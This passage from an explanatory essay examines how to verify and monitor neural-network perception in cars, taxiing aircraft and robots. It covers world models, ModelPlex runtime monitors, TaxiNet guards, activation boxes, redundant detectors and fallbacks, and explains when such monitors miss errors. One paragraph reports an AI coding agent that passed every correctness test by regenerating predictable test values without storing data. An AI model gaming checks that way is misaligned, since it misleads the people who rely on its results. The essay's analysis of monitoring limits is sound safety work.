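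If the person can also choose where to walk, the problem becomes a game, and the verifier looks for a strategy that keeps the car safe against every move the rules allow. The car has to choose its action based on the symbol, but the outcome depends on the exact positions, so the region computed for each symbol determines what the car can safely do.

Akinwande and colleagues treat a network that reads the exact state as the special case in which the sensor returns the state itself. On a real street, a camera or another sensor would have to supply the coordinates, and the missing proof would be about that sensor.

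### Has the model made the unproved claim easier?

Engineers once had to assume that the network is right, and now they have to assume that the model covers the real images. The new assumption is in one respect stronger. A model of the images provides a perception contract, with

M(s) = {h(ĝ(s, u)) : u in U}.

The network meets this contract if the model covers the real images. It can also meet the contract when the model omits something that doesn't affect the output, such as the clouds above a runway, so coverage is sufficient for conformance but not necessary.

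The coverage condition doesn't depend on the network h. A model that covers the real images still covers them after developers retrain the network, whereas conformance has to be tested again. Several manufacturers could share a model of the same airport, and a computer could check each new network against it. This seems to be the strongest reason to build such models, provided there is good evidence for the coverage condition.

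Reuse is risky because developers who keep changing a network until it passes may end up with one that passes only because of something the model omits. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) gives an example from software, where an AI agent had to speed up a program that stores data. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the data. It regenerated the test values on request, which it could do because they were predictable.

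The coverage condition is easier to test than correctness in that nobody has to define "pedestrian" to compare two images. However, Katz and colleagues point out that a generator is unlikely to reproduce any real image exactly. Engineers therefore have to count a real image as covered if it is within some distance r of a generated one, and the proof must then hold for every image within that distance.

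For the colour braking images, this is hopeless at present. The world model's root-mean-square error of 0.118 over 3,072 colour values corresponds to a distance of about 6.5 per image. Suppose a person fills ten pixels and differs from the background by half the brightness range. Removing her from the picture changes it by less than 6.5. A network that provably brakes for every image within that distance of her picture would also have to brake for the empty road. (The closest image the model can produce may be nearer than the error suggests, and errors in unimportant parts of the picture count as much as errors in important ones.)

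Engineers can compare the network's outputs instead of the pixels. Katz and colleagues found that their network made similar errors on simulator images and generated ones. This comparison is more relevant, but it tests conformance, so engineers have to repeat it for every network and lose the advantage of reuse.

A failure in the model is easier to check than a proof of safety. Engineers can recreate the failing scene and see whether the real system fails too, and Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in world models carry over to real systems. A proof of safety depends on the model having left nothing out, which no single experiment can confirm.

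### From a model of the camera to a model of the world

In principle, the same plan could work for any AI system. Engineers would write a formal model of the world the system acts in, state which outcomes are unacceptable, and prove that the system never causes them in the model.

Krentsel and colleagues explain what such a proof would leave open. Their subject is AI agents that write software, but their distinctions also apply to cameras. The *evaluation gap* is the possibility that a system passes its checks but breaks the stated requirements somewhere in the model. A sound proof closes this gap. The *requirement gap* is the difference between the stated requirements and what people want, and the *model gap* is the difference between the model and the world. A proof closes neither, because both the requirements and the model are assumptions of the proof.

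They argue that in an open and changing world nobody can generally certify that the model gap is closed, because no procedure before deployment can show that the model includes every future condition that matters. Smith made the underlying point in 1985.

A defender of world models can answer that a model only has to allow everything that could affect safety, which a loose model may do without describing the world completely. This answer is good for systems with a narrow interface, such as the device driver, and perhaps for a robot in a closed hall with fixed lighting. It is much weaker for a camera on a street. No useful network can pass verification there if the model allows every image, and someone has to justify whatever a stricter model leaves out.

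The defender can also say that people can inspect an explicit model and correct it. Krentsel and colleagues agree that important assumptions should be explicit, and they propose revising requirements and models with evidence from deployment. That is a good reason to write the model down, but it also means that a theorem about today's model may not apply to the next version, and that some mistakes will be found only after the system is in use.

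The complete result of the braking study, published in September 2026, covers one car, one stationary obstacle and greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their world models only on simulated images, and they state that no formal guarantee relates these models to the camera they replace. They propose training next on images from a real camera, which would show how far the measured fidelity carries over from simulation.

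## Checking the abstraction during operation

Nobody can prove in advance that a model covers everything a camera will capture, but an onboard computer can compare each run with the model as it happens. If the run has matched the model at every step so far, a proof that all runs of the model are safe also covers this run up to that point.

### A proof for the run in progress

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, worked out how to do this for computer-controlled physical systems. Their example is a water tank that holds at most m litres. At least every ε seconds, the controller measures the amount of water x and sets the flow f, which can fill or drain the tank by up to one litre per second. In the model, the controller may choose any flow with

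−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

Even if the flow continues for the full ε seconds, the tank then holds at most m litres, so by induction it never overflows.

That proof is about a model in which the water rises by exactly f litres per second and the controller obeys the rule. Real valves stick, and the real controller may be a program nobody has verified. The monitor therefore compares consecutive measurements. Let x be the earlier amount, x⁺ the later one, f⁺ the chosen flow and t⁺ the time between them. The monitor accepts the step if

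−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

The limits on f⁺ test the controller, the equation tests the physics, and the limits on t⁺ test whether the controller ran on time. The safety proof then carries over to the real tank:

1. Each accepted step is one that the model could have taken.
2. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so together they form a run of the model.
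3. Every run of the model from an allowed starting state is safe.
4. The tank is therefore safe now.

Before the system runs, software derives the monitor's formula from the model by trying to prove that the model can get from any x to any x⁺. The proof fails, and the monitor checks the unproved arithmetic conditions during operation. Checking them for actual numbers is quick because the difficult logic is already done. Monitoring the safety requirement itself would be simpler, but it would detect a violation only once the amount of water exceeds m and the tank has already overflowed.

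In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the machine and tried the resulting monitors on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical environment behaves like the model, and the monitors check whether it does.

### What the monitor assumes about its measurements

The monitor receives measurements of the water, which may be wrong. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) assumes that each measurement is within a known amount Δ of the true value. Before operation, engineers prove that the controller's choice is safe for *every* value within Δ of the measurement. During operation, the monitor checks that *some* value within Δ of the previous measurement could have led to one within Δ of the new measurement. Together, the proof and the check keep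 the true state inside the invariant.

The theorem applies only to "non-faulty sensors", which always stay within Δ. A footnote leaves faults to sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors. For a level gauge, calibration and physics can support the assumption that readings stay within Δ. For a camera with a neural network, that assumption is the perception contract that needed checking.

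Suppose a robot on a line must stay within 2 metres of the centre, and at each step it moves back by half its estimated position z. Its safety proof assumes that estimates are never off by more than 40 centimetres. The next estimate should then be within 80 centimetres of 0.5z, because each of the two estimates can be off by up to 40 centimetres. The monitor raises an alarm if the next estimate is outside that range.

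Now suppose the network always places the robot 3 metres too far to the right. The robot is at −1.5, the network reports 1.5, and the robot moves 0.75 metres to the left. It is now at −2.25, outside the safe region. The network reports 0.75, half the previous estimate, so the monitor accepts the step. It accepts all later steps too, while the robot settles 3 metres from the centre and the network reports that it is at the centre. The 3-metre error violates the theorem's assumption, so this outcome doesn't contradict the theorem, but the monitor cannot detect the violation.

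The monitor would detect an error that suddenly changed by more than 80 centimetres. Slow changes are harder to catch, because after n accepted steps the true value may have drifted from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1). In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft measures another aircraft's constant speed of 0.5, with Δ = 0.1. Ten accepted steps allow a drift of 2.2, more than four times the speed. To catch gradual drift, Mitsch and Platzer add a monitor that tracks which true values would fit all the measurements so far. It doesn't help with the robot's error, which was there from the start.

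A detector that outputs only "pedestrian" or "clear" gives such a monitor even less information. If the detector reports a pedestrian in one frame and nothing in the next, the monitor can flag the change, because people don't vanish in a tenth of a second. But if the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, its outputs are consistent with an empty road, so the monitor can't detect the error.

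### Rules on TaxiNet's internal values

Engineers can also look inside the network for signs that an output is wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for the taxiing aircraft by running TaxiNet on 5,554 images and marking those where its estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. A program then searched for combinations of values in the network's last layers that occurred only with such errors. One of the resulting rules checks whether the values of seven neurons fall within set limits, and the network was wrong on all 755 images that matched it.

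They used the rules that matched the most images as a guard, which rejects any image that matches at least one of them. Of the 11,108 images in the main data set, 9,125 passed.

| | All images | Images that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the correct zone | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading in the correct zone | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Average position error | 1.19 m | 1.07 m |
| Average heading error | 7.9° | 6.4° |

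The guard picks out unreliable images. TaxiNet put the heading in the wrong zone for 58% of the images the guard rejected and 24% of those that passed. But about two thirds of the heading errors (2,190 of 3,333) passed the guard. It also rejected 840 images for which TaxiNet had the right heading zone, although some of these rejections were justified, because an estimate can be off by more than 5 degrees and still fall in the right zone.

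The guard is weak against one of the most dangerous errors, the reading "centre, straight" when the aircraft is far to the left and pointing left. It caught two of the 91 left-pointing images that TaxiNet read as straight. It did better on position, reducing the share of far-left images read as "centre" from 38% to 32%. Overall, the guard reduces the estimated chance of the dangerous reading from 1.7% to 1.4%.

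After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that it almost never aborts, which they take as a sign that the mechanism works. In their model, each new picture has the same 17.9% chance of rejection regardless of the previous one, so the chance of ten in a row is about one in 30 million. But glare that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next. If a rejection is followed by another with probability 0.9, the chance of ten in a row is

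0.179 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 7%.

An aircraft that aborts that often is not much use.

### Comparing neuron values with those seen in training

The TaxiNet rules detect patterns that accompanied past errors, while the monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) detects patterns the network never produced in training. For each class, such as a type of traffic sign, they run the network on the training images it classifies correctly and record the values of the neurons in some of its last layers. The smallest and largest values of each neuron define a box. A class can have several boxes if its values form separate clusters. During operation, the monitor accepts the network's answer if the current values lie in a box for that class, and otherwise outputs "do not know".

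In a small example with two neurons, the values for one class lie between 0 and 0.04 at the first neuron and between 0.27 and 0.39 at the second. When the network assigns a new image to this class, the monitor accepts the answer if the values are 0.02 and 0.35 and raises an alarm if they are 0.3 and 0.45.

Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a data set and then tested them on all the classes. The data sets contained handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, small photographs and German traffic signs. They found that a network's confidence is a poor guide to novelty, because it tends to be close to 100% even for objects from classes left out of training. The boxes detected unfamiliar classes better, particularly when the network had been trained on only a few classes, and checking an image took less than a millisecond. Enlarging the boxes reduces false alarms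 but leaves more unfamiliar objects undetected.

Like the Cousots' abstractions, each box over-approximates a set of values, but this set contains only values recorded from a finite sample of what the camera may produce. Henzinger and colleagues prove that an alarm is always justified once the boxes have *converged*, meaning that no further image of a known class would enlarge them. Showing that the boxes have converged for pedestrians would require knowing every image of a pedestrian that the camera can produce, and hence knowing g.

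Even if the boxes converged, the monitor's acceptance of an answer would not guarantee that the answer was correct. Henzinger and colleagues explain that an object of another class may still produce values inside a box. They treat mistakes on familiar kinds of object as a separate problem. If a network overlooks a man behind a sheet of plywood because it treats him as background, his image may well produce the usual values for an empty road.

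A follow-up, *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021), considered more elaborate shapes but kept boxes, because a monitor must build, store and search its regions efficiently. More precise shapes would not remove the problem, because they would still describe the network's response to an image rather than the scene in front of the camera.

### A monitor that reads the same image

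To find out whether a symbol is true of the world, a monitor has to observe the world. If it does so through the same image as the network, we can treat the two as a single function. Let h′(i) be h(i) when the monitor accepts image i, and "unknown" when it raises an alarm. The soundness condition becomes

h′(g(s, e)) ∈ Acc(s) for every state s and all conditions e,

where "unknown" is acceptable in every state. This is the old condition with one more output, and proving it still requires g. A monitor that always raises an alarm satisfies it, just as the contract that allows every output does.

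The woman at the kerb and her photograph produce the same image, so the monitor must accept both or reject both. If it accepts both, it misses the network's mistake about one of them. If it rejects both, the car gets no usable output about a real woman in plain view.

Such a monitor can still be useful, because an image often contains clues that the network ignores. A separate check for flat advertisements, for example, might have prevented the false accusation against the businesswoman pictured on the bus. But the reliability of that check is also an empirical question about images. Zheng and colleagues point out more generally that the link between observations and symbols is often incomplete in open environments, and that perception alone cannot remove the resulting uncertainty.

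### Two detectors and their shared failures

Engineers might hope to escape the circle with a second detector. If each detector misses a person in one frame in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both miss her in

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of frames. Without independence, the second factor has to be the chance that detector B misses her *given that A has missed her*.

| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Frames in which both miss |
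|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

Two detectors can share failures without any direct connection between them. Suppose 1% of frames are dark. Each detector misses 9% of people in the dark and 0.01% in good light, which gives an overall miss rate of about 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that, within each kind of light, their misses are independent. Then both miss in

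0.01 × 0.09² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.000081

of frames, or about 1 in 12,000. This is 81 times the figure for full independence. Nearly all the joint misses happen in the dark, where a miss by A is a sign that B is likely to miss too.

In general, if the two detectors miss with probabilities a(e) and b(e) in conditions e, and their misses are independent once e is fixed, the joint miss rate is

(average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b.

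The covariance is positive when the conditions that are hard for one detector also tend to be hard for the other. TaxiNet, for instance, makes far more heading errors in dark images than in bright ones, so a second network that also did worse on dark images would share many of its errors.

If both networks use the same camera, both lack the information that g leaves out. Suppose dirt on the lens hides a person completely in one frame in 10,000. Ten networks with independent errors would all miss her in one frame in 10³⁰, but ten networks that share this camera all miss her in at least one frame in 10,000. Networks can also share the mistakes of the people who labelled their training data, as those in the dashcam study did.

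A second sensor of a different kind works better and, for quantities that instruments measure, can remove the circularity. Suppose the robot carries an accurate satellite receiver, and the monitor raises an alarm when the receiver and the network differ by more than 40 centimetres. The monitor then catches the constant 3-metre error immediately. The unproved premise is now about the receiver, and calibration and physics support it. But if the receiver always works, the robot could steer by it and wouldn't need the network. If the receiver sometimes loses its signal, the monitor can't check the network at those times.

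No comparable instrument can detect whether something is a pedestrian. A laser scanner can indicate that something solid is 10 metres ahead, and physics supports that reading better than any evidence supports the detector's output. The scanner can therefore catch some of the detector's worst mistakes, but the car will also brake for cardboard boxes, and heavy rain may affect both sensors. Relying on the scanner replaces one unproved premise with another that may be much better supported.

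Redundancy also increases false alarms if the car brakes whenever either detector reports a person. If each detector gives one false alarm per 1,000 frames at 10 frames a second, two detectors give about 72 false alarms an hour instead of 36. If the car brakes only when both detectors report a person, there are fewer false alarms but almost twice as many misses as with one detector.

### What the system can do after an alarm

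An alarm makes a system safer only if the system can do something safe in response. A common design, called *Simplex*, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simpler, verified one and switches to the simpler one when a monitor raises an alarm. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex monitors work the same way but also check the physical part of the model and have proofs of correctness. Zheng and colleagues still use Simplex as the basis of their proposal for systems with large pretrained models.

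How well switching works depends on when the monitor finds the problem. If the controller chooses an unsafe flow for the water tank, the monitor can discard the command before it reaches the valve, and Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback then preserves safety. A difference between the model and the physical world can be detected only after it has had an effect, which may be too late because a physical system, unlike a program, can't backtrack. *ModelPlex* therefore includes a monitor that switches early if a deviation of limited size could make the next state unsafe. The limit is necessary because no fallback can be safe if the world may depart from the model by any amount.

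The water tank has a fallback that needs no perception. Zero flow satisfies the controller's rule at any water level, unless the tank is already too full. The controller can therefore close the valves even when the level gauge has failed completely, and the tank stays safe as long as the valves stay shut.

Stopping plays the same role for a vehicle, but it takes time and space. Suppose the aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres per second and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs

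10² / (2 × 2) = 25 metres

to stop. If it is pointing 12 degrees away from the centre line and keeps that heading, it moves about 5.2 metres sideways while braking. The taxiway ends 8 metres from the line, so braking is safe if the aircraft starts no more than 2.8 metres from the line on that side. An aircraft 4 metres out would leave the taxiway with its brakes on.

The aircraft can brake without a camera, but knowing whether braking is still safe requires knowing where the aircraft is, and the alarm means that the position estimate may be wrong. A fallback without perception is therefore safe if the system can rest safely in its final state, a fixed sequence of commands gets it there safely from every state it might be in, and engineers can reliably bound those states. They could do this using the last trustworthy measurement and a limit on how far the vehicle can have moved since.

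The second condition depends strongly on speed. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft needs a quarter of the distance to stop, moves only 1.3 metres sideways, and can brake safely from up to 6.7 metres out. A warehouse robot at walking pace can simply stop, whereas stopping in a motorway lane may be as dangerous as whatever set off the alarm.

An aircraft can't stop in flight, but in Mitsch and Platzer's example it can avoid another aircraft by flying in a circle. This fallback is safe only for certain positions, directions and speeds of the other aircraft. The controller therefore needs measurements of the other aircraft to choose it safely, and the proof again assumes that the measurement errors stay within a known bound.
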